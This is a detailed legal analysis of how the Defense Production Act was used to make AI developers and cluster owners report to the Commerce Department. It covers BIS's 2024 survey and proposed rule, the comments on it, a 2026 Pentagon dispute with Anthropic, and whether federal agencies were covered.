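- It had to know how companies protected their models, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model on which defense suppliers relied.
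- It had to know which dangerous capabilities developers had found, because hostile states or groups might use the models to develop weapons and the government might need to invest in countermeasures.

Industrial-base surveys ordinarily count producers and their equipment. Questions about a product's reliability and security also fit such a survey when defense suppliers depend on the product. The tests for biological weapons and self-replication fit less well, because a model's usefulness to a terrorist has little to do with whether an aircraft manufacturer can obtain it. To justify including them, BIS had to rely on the term "national defense", which is probably broad enough because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

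Another weakness of the preamble is that its examples of military AI, such as software that flies an uncrewed aircraft, are mostly specialised systems rather than large general-purpose models. BIS wrote that foundation models "could" improve defense products, but this was still largely a forecast in 2024.

Mehra doubts that the order was really about defense. She argues that its grounds were vague worries about ethics, transparency and algorithmic bias, and that the information would mainly help officials design future regulation. However, several phrases she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy, which apply to the whole document. Section 4.2 requires information about training, security and dangerous capabilities, and does not mention jobs or the labelling of AI-generated content. Buchanan's remark about safety before public release is better evidence for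 her view.

The claim that safety reporting is regulation was also prominent at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024 titled "White House Overreach on AI". Chilson (2024), testifying for the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, told members in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the use of the DPA undermined some of the order's other goals. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "pretty excessive overreach from the statute", according to the House Oversight Committee. Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, rejected the charge of overreach, according to Akin Gump's *House Committees Hold Hearings on AI Implementation and IP Protections* (2024).

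A duty to answer questions is a burden and may change how a company behaves. A developer that must disclose bad test results might fix the model, or might run fewer tests. But the company still decides what to build, how to train it and when to release it. The objection would have been very strong if Commerce had used the answers to forbid a release, because section 705 gives it no power to do that. The objection to the survey alone is mainly about what the government might do later.

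Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and asked whether anyone could trust Commerce with companies' most valuable secrets. Thierer's answer, excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Broad and Overreaching Reporting Requirements in the White House AI EO*, is no. Mace exaggerated when she said that firms had to share the information daily. Her main point stands, because officials who leak can be imprisoned under the DPA, but the law does nothing to stop a foreign hacker. The risk of hacking is a reason to collect less information or store it more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether BIS had the authority to ask for it.

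### Ongoing reports and the role of Congress

The order departed most clearly from BIS's practice of one-time surveys by demanding ongoing reports. Under the existing rules, according to another commentary on Mondaq, nobody had to report anything until BIS issued a survey. In its comment on the proposed rule, Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) therefore objected to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting.

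This objection concerns the gathering of information, but it hardly applies to the January survey, which BIS issued only once. Past practice supports the critics' case against permanent reporting, although the Act's text supports BIS. Section 705 authorises the government to "require such reports and the keeping of such records" without limiting how often. It also says the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that it has other uses. Bullock concludes that nothing in the Act prevents a continuous survey. The critics' best answer is that a study with no end and no planned report is not really a study. BIS would then have to show that the constant flow of information helped it administer the Act, and the preamble's reference to "up-to-date information" for policy decisions is a rather weak explanation of how it did so.

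Congress had also passed no law on AI reporting. Mace told the March hearing that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the proposed rule but also urged Congress to authorise it explicitly. An explicit law would have been safer, but one was necessary only if section 705 was not already clear enough.

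Mehra argues that a court might find section 705 unclear under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* that judges should hesitate to read a vague statute as giving the executive a power of great economic or political significance. As evidence of that significance, she cites the possible cost of compliance and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024, but she admits she has no dollar figures. BIS estimated that the proposed reports would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. The Chamber of Commerce thought this estimate too low, but even ten times as much work would be a minor expense for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. The doctrine would matter far more if the government claimed that section 705 allowed it to license AI models.

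Mehra also relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton issued under a different statute and looked for a clear "nexus" between the order and the statute's purposes. By that standard, she writes, an AI order needs a concrete link to defense capabilities, specific threats and measures that serve tangible defense needs. She concedes that courts would probably defer to President Trump if he ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She therefore objects more to President Biden's reasons than to compulsory disclosure. She also suggests that a lawful order could require developers to train their models to counter attacks by adversaries, which would interfere with a company's work much more than a questionnaire does.

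### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic in a very different way. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wanted those restrictions removed, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Fortune (2026) reported a deadline of 5:01 p.m. that Friday. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon might invoke the DPA or declare the company a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it.

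Several news organisations confirmed the threat through anonymous sources. An Associated Press report, carried in 2 News' *Pentagon AI Anthropic*, attributes it to a person familiar with the meeting and a senior Pentagon official. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also describes a threat to use the software whether or not the company agreed. Around midday in Washington on the day of the deadline, Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) still reported only that Hegseth had threatened to invoke the DPA.

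Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) explains why the Biden reports were a poor precedent for Hegseth's threat. President Biden had used title VII of the Act, which covers information, while Hegseth was probably threatening to use title I, which covers supply. Agencies routinely use title I to put government orders first. The President can also require a company to accept a contract, and can set conditions when he allocates materials, services and facilities, but these two powers are largely untested in modern times.

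How far the Defense Production Act's powers would have reached depended on what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same Claude model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for an existing product on new terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power may favour the government here. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards, the government's case would be weaker, because that looks like an order to make something new. Commerce's regulations let companies reject an order for an item they do not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled free speech question, since a company's choices in training a model might count as expression.

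The arguments of 2024 apply unevenly to this dispute. The critics' best argument against the reports was that the DPA exists to secure supply, but that argument would have helped Hegseth, who wanted supply. The major questions doctrine would have been a bigger problem for him than for BIS, because he was claiming a much larger power on less certain text. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The parties had also partly switched positions. In a statement on the Senate Banking Committee website, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats, now objected that Congress had not passed the DPA to let officials "extort American companies".

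James Baker, a former military appeals judge, treated the two powers differently in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. He suggested that the allocation power might be better kept for an emergency, but wrote that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong", a passage that Bullock quotes. Baker still expected the use of section 705 on AI companies to cause controversy.

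The reports of 2024 made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, because a president had applied the Act to AI developers and the leading developers had accepted it. Anthropic could still dispute what the Act allows the government to demand. Under section 705, officials could have required Anthropic to describe Claude's safeguards and say who had tested them, but they could not have used the section to make the company supply Claude without those safeguards.

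## The September 2024 proposed rule

The January survey was conducted only once, but the order called for ongoing reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore proposed a regulation in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024. It would have added a section 702.7 to the existing rules on industrial-base surveys, requiring quarterly notices from anyone who trained a large enough model or obtained a large enough computing cluster. A BIS press release two days earlier described the proposal as a requirement for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers".

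BIS gave the public a month to comment. It never issued a final rule, so nobody ever owed a report under section 702.7.

### From the first notice to the last affirmation

The proposed rule applied to a "covered U.S. person", its term for everyone who would have had to report. Such a person had to notify BIS of any "applicable activity" that was under way or planned for the next six months. The term covered two things:

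- conducting a training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above the rule's limits for network speed and operations per second.

The notice was an email, due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, about two weeks after the end of each quarter. It only had to identify the activities. BIS would then ask for the details:

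1. BIS sent questions, and the respondent had 30 calendar days to answer all of them.
2. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the respondent had 14 days to correct it after BIS pointed this out. BIS could send it back again until it was complete.
3. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the respondent had seven days, but could ask for more time.
4. Once the respondent had no more activities to notify, it had to confirm this by email on each quarterly date for the next seven quarters. It could then stop until it had a new activity.

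The questions had to cover the subjects that the order listed for model developers, but they "may not be limited to" those subjects. Bullock concludes that BIS would have had "extremely broad and flexible information-gathering capabilities". The list omitted a cluster's location and computing power, even though these were the main facts about clusters that the order called for. BIS could still have asked for them under the open-ended wording.

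The proposed rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions and did not require a company to wait for BIS before starting training.

### A training run planned for September

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. In February, a company decides to begin a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 September. The run ends in November, and the company plans no other large run or cluster. The dates of BIS's actions are invented, but the deadlines follow from the rule.

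| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company must send its first notice, which covers activities planned up to 15 October. |
| 1 May | BIS sends questions. |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due. |
| 10 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete. |
| 24 June | The corrected answer is due. |
| 1 July | BIS asks for a clarification. |
| 8 July | The clarification is due. |
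| 15 July | The second notice is due, because the run is still planned. |
| 1 September | Training begins. |
| 15 October | The third notice is due, with the run under way. |
| 15 January 2026 | The fourth notice is due, for the quarter in which the run ended. |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The company affirms on seven quarterly dates that it has no applicable activities. |

A single three-month run would therefore have produced four notices and seven affirmations over two and a half years. Each notice could have led to new questions from BIS, although a company whose information had not changed could simply say so. Companies that had completed the January survey likewise had to report only what was new or different.

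In this example, BIS has its answers almost two months before training starts. It would have learned much less about a run decided on at short notice. If the company decided on 20 April and began training on 1 June, its first notice would not have been due until 15 July. A cluster rated at 10²⁰ operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed could have passed the threshold by the end of June.

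### Changes to the order's thresholds

BIS kept the order's main number for models and its main number for clusters, but changed several of the conditions around them.

| | The order's interim terms | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General threshold for models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
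| Speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network speed within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No such condition |
| One multiplication and addition in a single step | Not specified | Two operations |
| What triggers the cluster duty | Acquiring, developing or possessing | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession |

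The higher network speed made the rule narrower. A cluster whose machines were linked at 200 gigabits per second met the order's condition but not the proposed one. Dropping the single-site condition made the rule broader, because a company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting its chips between two buildings and joining them with a fast connection. But BIS may not have removed that condition completely. Its explanation of the change refers to "networking", while the regulation kept the order's phrase "data center networking", which a company could have read as the network inside one data centre.

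The words "without sparsity" would have clarified that companies should not count calculations that a chip skips. But BIS did not specify numerical precision, so a company with 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips still could not have been sure whether to report.

The rule on combined steps mattered for models near the threshold. A developer that counted a combined multiplication and addition as one operation might calculate a total of 6 × 10²⁵ and think it was well below the threshold. BIS's method would count two operations, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have to give notice.

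BIS also defined training, which the order had not. The definition covers "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and includes pre-training and fine-tuning. Compute used by a large model to generate data for a smaller one probably would not have counted, since generating data is not learning from it. It was less clear whether a company had to add separate stages together. If it used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total was above the threshold, but neither stage was. The threshold applied to a "training run", and the definition treated "training" and "training run" as the same thing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) complained that this was unclear and asked BIS to list the activities that companies did not have to report.

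### Two problems in the drafting

The proposed rule defined a dual-use foundation model in the same words as the order, but it required a notice for "any AI model training run" above the threshold, whether or not the model met that definition. Training a very large model that only forecast the weather would have required a notice, even if the model posed no risk to security. BIS's introduction to the rule suggests that the agency did not intend this, because it describes the requirements as applying to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its introduction, so a cautious developer would have sent the notice.

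The simpler test was more practical because a company could apply it before training began. The extra notices would also have added little burden, since few people were likely to spend that much on a specialised model. Most of the questions that followed a notice concerned dual-use foundation models, so the developer of a weather model would have had little to answer.

The wording could also cover models below the notification threshold, because once a company had given notice of a large cluster, BIS had to ask about the weights and red-team results of "any" dual-use foundation models.

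The proposed rule may also have missed some clusters that already existed. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, while the proposed rule covered "coming into possession" of one. A cloud provider that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect, and was neither expanding it nor training a large model, arguably would have had nothing to report. The January survey went only to model developers, so it would not have filled this gap.

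The difference in wording also made it unclear what a company had to file after its first report on a cluster. Under the regulation's text, a company that only kept its cluster had no applicable activity and could begin its seven affirmations. In its introduction, however, BIS told companies to keep filing as long as they met the reporting requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether a company had to keep reporting the same cluster. CCIA proposed letting a company simply affirm that the cluster was still operating.

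### Who counted as a covered U.S. person

BIS defined "company", which the order had left undefined, as a corporation, partnership, association or "any other organized group of persons", whether or not it sought a profit. It gave academic institutions and research centres as examples.

The duty to give notice depended on the still broader term "covered U.S. person", which included:

- any U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident;
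- any individual located in the United States;
- any entity organised under the laws of the United States or of a jurisdiction within it, including the entity's foreign branches.

A non-profit laboratory, a university or a single researcher would therefore have had the same duties as OpenAI, for models as well as clusters. The order required a narrow group to report models and a broad group to report clusters, and the proposed rule removed that difference. Section 705 allowed BIS to do this because it covers "any person".

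The definition does not mention companies incorporated abroad, so a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would apparently not have had to report it, although an American subsidiary that owned the same cluster would have. Neither definition mentions federal agencies.

### BIS's estimates and the argument over burden

BIS estimated that zero to 15 of these people and organisations would cross the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the number to rise as the industry grew, unless it raised the thresholds.

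Because so few companies were involved, BIS certified that the rule would have no significant impact on small businesses and did not have to analyse the effects on them in detail. Under the standards it cited, a small business has at most $47 million in annual revenue and 1,500 employees. BIS reasoned that an organisation of that size could not normally obtain enough computing power.

BIS did not show how it reached its total of 5,000 hours of work a year. If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. The Chamber of Commerce mistakenly called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected for each company. If only five companies had to report, the same total would average 1,000 hours each.

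CCIA and the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), agreed with the Chamber that the estimate was too low. The Chamber gave the most specific explanation, which was that a report would need contributions from the staff who run the computers, build the models and test them, from those who forecast customers' demand for computing power, and from lawyers. This is plausible, particularly for a cloud provider that had to predict its clusters six months ahead. But none of the three groups offered an alternative figure, so their comments show only that the true cost might be higher. The Center for AI Policy replied in effect that the cost was minimal compared with that of developing a large model or running a large cluster.

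SIIA also worried about start-ups. Few start-ups could afford a run of 10²⁶ operations, but one that could might still lack the large legal and compliance departments of an established company.

### The position of open-source projects

Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked what the rule meant for an American programmer who contributes to an open-source AI project in her free time. If the project later crosses the threshold, she may not know who started it, where they live or what they plan to do next. The rule probably would not have applied to her just for writing some of the code, since only a person "conducting" the training run had to notify BIS. But it did not explain which members of a loose international group were conducting a run, and the phrase "any other organized group of persons" could have covered the whole group.

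The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) adds that the weights of such a model may have no clear owner or possessor. The think tank feared that reporting duties would discourage people from contributing. This danger is fairly remote, because somebody has to pay for the tens of thousands of chips used in a training run, and BIS could have treated whoever paid as the responsible party.

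Mozilla also asked when an idea becomes a plan. A start-up might discuss a large model long before it could pay for one. The proposed rule required notice of activities that a person "plans", but did not define the word. It defined "knowledge" by reference to the export-control rules, but did not use that term in the reporting requirements.

### Disagreement over the thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation supported collecting data on the AI industry but wanted BIS to use performance as the trigger instead of compute. It cited July 2024 draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, for assessing misuse risk from a model's capabilities. A performance trigger would not have worked, however, for a notice due before training began. BIS could have used performance tests for finished models alongside the compute threshold, but it would have had to choose the tests and keep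 them up to date.

The Center for AI Policy accepted compute as an interim threshold that BIS would adjust over time. Mozilla and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, both suggested adjustments every six months, but for opposite reasons. Mozilla feared that an outdated threshold would apply to more and more ordinary developers as training runs grew. Encode Justice's *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* raised the concern that it would miss dangerous models as developers learned to achieve the same results with less compute. Raising the threshold would have eased Mozilla's concern but allowed more of the models that worried Encode Justice to go unreported.

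In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) suggested that 10¹⁹ operations per second might be a more suitable threshold for clusters. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He reasoned that the threshold should include any machine that could train a reportable model in roughly one quarter. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the order's threshold needs just under 12 days to train such a model, and one at his proposed threshold, a tenth as fast, needs about 116. His change would have lowered the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold to between about 5,000 and 10,000, so more companies would have had to report.

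Encode Justice also objected to the vague word "primarily" in the order's lower threshold for biological models. If "primarily" means more than half, the threshold could cover a model trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, but not one trained on 200 units, 80 of them biological, even though the second used more biological data. The group suggested either a stated percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and acknowledged that both had flaws. BIS had postponed the question by leaving biological models to a separate survey.

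SIIA and CCIA were more concerned with how companies would calculate their totals. Both asked BIS to draw on the method of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers whose members had agreed on a set of principles after the January survey. A common method would have made the reports comparable, but the companies subject to the rule would have had a large part in deciding how to calculate their own totals.

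### How often to report

Businesses wanted to report less often. The Chamber of Commerce asked for one report a year, and SIIA and CCIA asked for one or two. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for two a year and more time to answer questions. CCIA also wanted the 30-day deadline extended to 60 days, and pointed out that BIS, too, would struggle to review so much information each quarter.

Supporters of the rule, by contrast, worried that a lot could happen between quarterly reports. Encode Justice cited a news report that a leading developer had given its safety team only nine days to test a new model before release. It argued that under the proposed schedule, BIS might not have heard of such an incident for two and a half months. The group therefore wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's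 release.

Others proposed that companies report certain events promptly, rather than wait for the next quarterly report. Chaudhry suggested a deadline of a week for unexpected capabilities, and Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested five days for major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* also recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule.

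These positions were easier to reconcile than they look. A company's security arrangements may change little in three months, so a yearly description could have been enough if the company also had to report important events promptly. BIS also did not need section 702.7 for every urgent question, since section 705 already allowed it to survey a company separately. A fixed duty to report would still have been useful, because BIS could not have asked about a discovery it did not know about.

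### What to ask and how to protect the answers

SIIA's comment indicates some of what the January questionnaire covered. It refers to questions about performance benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities. SIIA also asked BIS to focus less on whether a company would "pause" development and more on whether the right safeguards are in place, which suggests that the questionnaire had raised the possibility of a pause. SIIA wanted room for longer explanations because some safeguards are part of the application built around a model, and because outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a company may release the model.

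According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Mozilla wanted BIS to also ask about training data and tests for bias, to help the government address wider economic and social problems. Mozilla's questions would have been harder to defend in court, because bias in a commercial model is much less connected to the DPA than cyberattacks are.

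Chaudhry wanted more detail on red-team tests, including the raw data, unusual results and anonymous profiles of the testers. In his example, 100 biologists test whether a model makes it easier to produce a biological weapon. The average improvement might be 10 per cent, while ten of them achieve 20 per cent and another ten achieve nothing. A report that gave only the average would omit the most important result. Raw data would have let BIS check a company's conclusions, but would also have given it methods for misusing the model.

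Several commenters doubted that BIS could keep such material safe. The proposed rule used email for the quarterly notices and left the method of submitting answers to later instructions. SIIA warned against sending an encrypted attachment in one email and its password in another, because an intruder who broke into the inbox would have both. It recommended storing the information in an isolated system and suggested a web portal like the one CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses for software suppliers. The Center for AI Policy favoured an encrypted file-sharing platform. These concerns were well founded, and BIS could have addressed them easily.

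The business groups also asked BIS to assure them that the Freedom of Information Act would not apply to the reports. BIS had already said it would treat all submissions as confidential under the DPA, so a further statement would mostly have reassured them.

Other commenters wanted BIS to share information. IAPS wanted it to pass safety and security information to other organisations and perhaps become a clearing house for such information. Mozilla wanted BIS to tell other AI companies and open-source developers about threats and vulnerabilities. The DPA's confidentiality rule would have made it difficult for BIS to share a company's own answers.

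### Support for the rule and proposals to extend it

METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the proposal valuable and "thoughtfully limited in scope". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expected the rule to affect few organisations, if any, at the time. Encode Justice strongly supported the proposal and argued that the armed forces would adopt AI more confidently if they knew the models were reliable.

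Some supporters thought BIS would depend too heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Palisade Research, IAPS and Chaudhry proposed a channel for employees to contact BIS directly. Palisade also wanted quarterly staff interviews, forecasts of when dangerous capabilities might appear, and a short summary for non-experts. Employees are often the first to notice that a report is misleading, so a protected channel would have given BIS a check on company reports that the proposed rule lacked.

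Chaudhry's plan for a national registry of chips went much further. Chip sellers and data centres would report large collections of advanced chips, and cloud companies would verify the identity of domestic customers who rented a lot of computing power. Within a year, sellers would also have to confirm the chips' locations by technical means. Such a registry could reveal a cluster whose owner had failed to report it, but it would have extended monitoring from at most 15 companies to a whole market.

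None of these proposals would have required federal agencies to report. There is no such request in the comments from the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, SIIA, Mozilla, the Center for Data Innovation, Encode Justice and Chaudhry, or in the published summaries from IAPS, Palisade Research and the Center for AI Policy. Government bodies have other roles in the proposals that mention them. IAPS wanted other public sector bodies to take part in the reporting process, and the Center for AI Policy suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Defense Department's AI office to learn which innovations the military needed.

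## Why the duties did not reach federal agencies

No official explanation is known for why federal agencies did not have to report their own models and computing clusters. Section 4.2 of the order gives no reason, and BIS gave none when it proposed its rule, so any explanation is an inference. The most convincing is that the President can order a department to report, and so needed the Defense Production Act (DPA) only for people and organisations he could not command. The wording of the order fits this explanation and the text of the Act mostly does, although BIS's own survey rules complicate it.

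### "Agencies" and "entities" in the order

The order uses different terms for government bodies and for those who owed reports. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines "agency" as the Paperwork Reduction Act does, but excludes independent regulatory agencies. The definition covers the executive departments, the armed services and government corporations. When President Biden asked these bodies to act, he addressed them as agencies or named the official in charge. He only "encouraged" the independent regulators to take part.

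The duty to report on models in Section 4.2(a) applied to "companies", a word that does not ordinarily include the Defense Department. Companies had to give their information to "the Federal Government", which already includes federal agencies. The section does not use the word "agency" for anyone who had to report.

The duty on clusters is harder to interpret, because it applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities". The Department of Energy is an organisation, and elsewhere the order uses these words in ways that include government bodies. Section 2 tells agencies to consider the views of "other agencies", industry, academics and "other relevant organizations". Section 3(f), which defines commercially available information, refers to "governmental or non-governmental entities". So an agency is not exempt from the cluster duty merely because it is not a business.

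Still, the narrower reading is probably right. Lawyers usually interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it, and the specific terms here, "companies" and "individuals", both refer to parties outside the government. Section 3(f) also shows that the drafters could write "governmental" when they wanted to include government bodies.

The order's treatment of secret systems is further evidence. Section 4.1 directs NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests, but exempts AI that is part of a national security system, meaning a federal information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar work. Section 4.2(a) contains no such exemption. If the cluster duty had applied to agencies, the Pentagon and the intelligence services would have had to tell Commerce where their largest clusters were, and they would very likely have asked for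 an exemption. A rule needs to exempt only those it would otherwise cover, so the lack of an exemption fits better with a duty that never applied to agencies than with a deliberate choice to include them.

### The wording of the proposed rule

BIS's proposal raises a similar problem because its term "covered U.S. person" included any entity "organized under the laws of the United States". In a sense this describes every federal department, since Congress creates departments by statute, but the phrase normally refers to a body formed under a general corporation law. The proposal's reference to an entity's "foreign branches" also fits a bank or a software company better than a government department.

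Government corporations are a less clear case. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity producer, as a corporation, and BIS's definition of a company did not require a profit motive. On the text alone, the authority might have had to report a large enough cluster. But it is also an agency under the order's definition, and nothing suggests that BIS meant to cover such bodies.

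The definition also covered every U.S. citizen, but the duty is most sensibly read as falling on whoever was responsible for the training run. Under a literal reading, a government scientist who conducted a large run would have had to notify BIS personally, even if her agency did not have to. Every engineer who helped conduct a run at OpenAI would also have had to send a notice, which BIS almost certainly did not intend.

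In the rest of the proposal, BIS assumes that respondents are outside the government. It wrote in the Federal Register that it was using its DPA authority to collect information "from U.S. companies". The proposed rule required notices by email and had no procedure for classified information, so an intelligence agency could not have complied. But a company working on a classified contract would have had the same difficulty, so BIS may simply not have thought about secret projects.

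### How Congress changed the definition of "person"

Section 705 covers "any person". The Act's current definition of "person", in 50 U.S.C. 4552(15) as reproduced on FindLaw, includes individuals, corporations, partnerships, associations, other organised groups of persons, and their successors or representatives. It also includes "any State or local government or agency thereof", but does not mention the United States or its agencies.

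The original Defense Production Act of 1950 defined a person to include "the United States or any agency thereof", along with any other government and its subdivisions. For the Act's first four decades, the President could therefore in principle have used section 705 to demand information from a federal department. The department would not have faced a fine if it refused, because a proviso exempted governments from all of the Act's punishments.

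Congress removed the reference in 1992. The amendment notes in Chan Robles' *General Provisions*, an online copy of an older edition of the statute, show that Congress replaced the whole definitions section that year.

| | Definition of 1950 | Definition since 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, corporations and other organised groups | Included | Included |
| State and local governments | Included | Included |
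| The United States and its agencies | Included | Not mentioned |
| Foreign governments | Included, as "any other government" | Not mentioned |
| Punishment of governments | Ruled out | No exemption |

The notes give no reason for the change. The U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* (1992) states its purpose as revitalising the country's defense industrial base, which does not explain the change either. Since Congress rewrote the entire section, its drafters may have dropped the federal government without much thought. But they kept state and local governments in the definition of "person", so they had not forgotten that the term could cover governments. The amendment history in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) shows that Congress revised the definitions again in 1994, 2003 and 2009. It never put the United States back, even in 2003, when it also added industry studies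 to section 705.

Other definitions in the section support the exclusion. A "defense contractor" is "any person who enters into a contract with the United States", which treats the person and the United States as different parties. A "guaranteeing agency" is "a department or agency of the United States", so Congress named federal agencies when it meant to include them.

Congress has also named federal agencies as persons in other statutes. The definition in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6202*, from a statute on energy policy, includes "the government and any agency of the United States". Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 42* has nearly the same words in a law on energy shortages. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014), from an export-control statute that the Secretary of Commerce administered, includes "any government or agency thereof". These comparisons are some evidence,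 but much weaker than Congress's removal of such words from the DPA itself, because different committees write different statutes, often decades apart.

### The presumption that a "person" is not the government

The definition does not conclusively exclude federal agencies, because it begins with "includes", and a list that follows that word is usually not complete. A lawyer could therefore argue that a federal agency is still a person under the Act, even though the list no longer mentions agencies.

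American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the sovereign, here the government, unless the statute indicates otherwise.

In *United States v. Cooper Corporation* (1941), the federal government sued a group of tyre manufacturers under the Sherman Act, an antitrust law. The Act let "any person" injured by an illegal agreement recover three times the loss. It defined "person" to include corporations and associations existing under the laws of the United States, wording that resembles the phrase BIS used in 2024. The Supreme Court held that the government was not a person under the Act and could not sue for such damages. It added that the rule was not absolute, and that a court could consider the law's purpose, subject matter, context and legislative history, and how the executive had interpreted it.

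In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state was not a "person" that private individuals could sue under the False Claims Act on the federal government's behalf. One of its reasons was that a different section of the Act expressly defined "person" to include states, for that section only. The DPA's definition of "person" invites a similar inference because it lists state and local governments but not the federal government.

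In the most recent of these cases, *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), a company sued the Postal Service for using its patented method of processing undeliverable mail. While the suit was pending, the Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review the patent under a procedure open to a "person" accused of infringing a business-method patent. The office cancelled the company's patent claims, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency was not a "person" who could use the procedure.

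Justice Sotomayor's majority opinion, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Return Mail v. U.S. Postal Service*, bases the presumption on common usage and on the Dictionary Act, which defines ordinary words for all federal laws. According to SCOTUSblog, a website that covers the Court, the Act's definition of "person" covers individuals and businesses but not governments, unless the context indicates otherwise. The vote was six to three, but according to the law firm McDermott's *Federal Agencies Ruled Not ‘Persons’*, all nine justices appear to have accepted the presumption and disagreed only about whether the Postal Service had overcome it.

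The Postal Service had argued that the presumption should be strongest when treating the government as a person would make it liable, and weakest when doing so would benefit it. The lawyers Castanias and Lou report that the Court rejected this distinction. The distinction would not have helped BIS, because a reporting duty backed by criminal penalties is a burden, and the presumption would still have been strongest.

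The Court described the presumption as a rule for statutes with no express definition. The DPA has one, but it is an open list, as was the definition in *Cooper*, where the government still lost. The case for exclusion is stronger under the DPA than it was in *Cooper*, because Congress once named the United States and later stopped doing so.

The best argument that the duties did reach federal agencies draws on Justice Breyer's dissent in *Return Mail*. According to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, he applied the considerations listed in *Cooper* and thought they showed an intention to include the government in the patent law. Under the DPA, those considerations conflict, because the legislative history favours excluding the government but the executive's own interpretation does not.

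### BIS's wider definition

BIS's general rules on industrial-base surveys extend the term "person" to federal agencies, which is practical because the government owns part of the industrial base. A section of the DPA, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023), lets the President install equipment in "plants, factories, and other industrial facilities owned by the Federal Government". A survey of ammunition production that left out government plants would misrepresent the country's capacity.

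A regulation cannot give an agency more power than the statute does, so BIS's definition may exceed its authority. A court would be unlikely to decide the question, because if BIS and the Defense Department disagreed about a questionnaire, they would normally take the dispute to the Justice Department, whose Office of Legal Counsel advises agencies on such questions.

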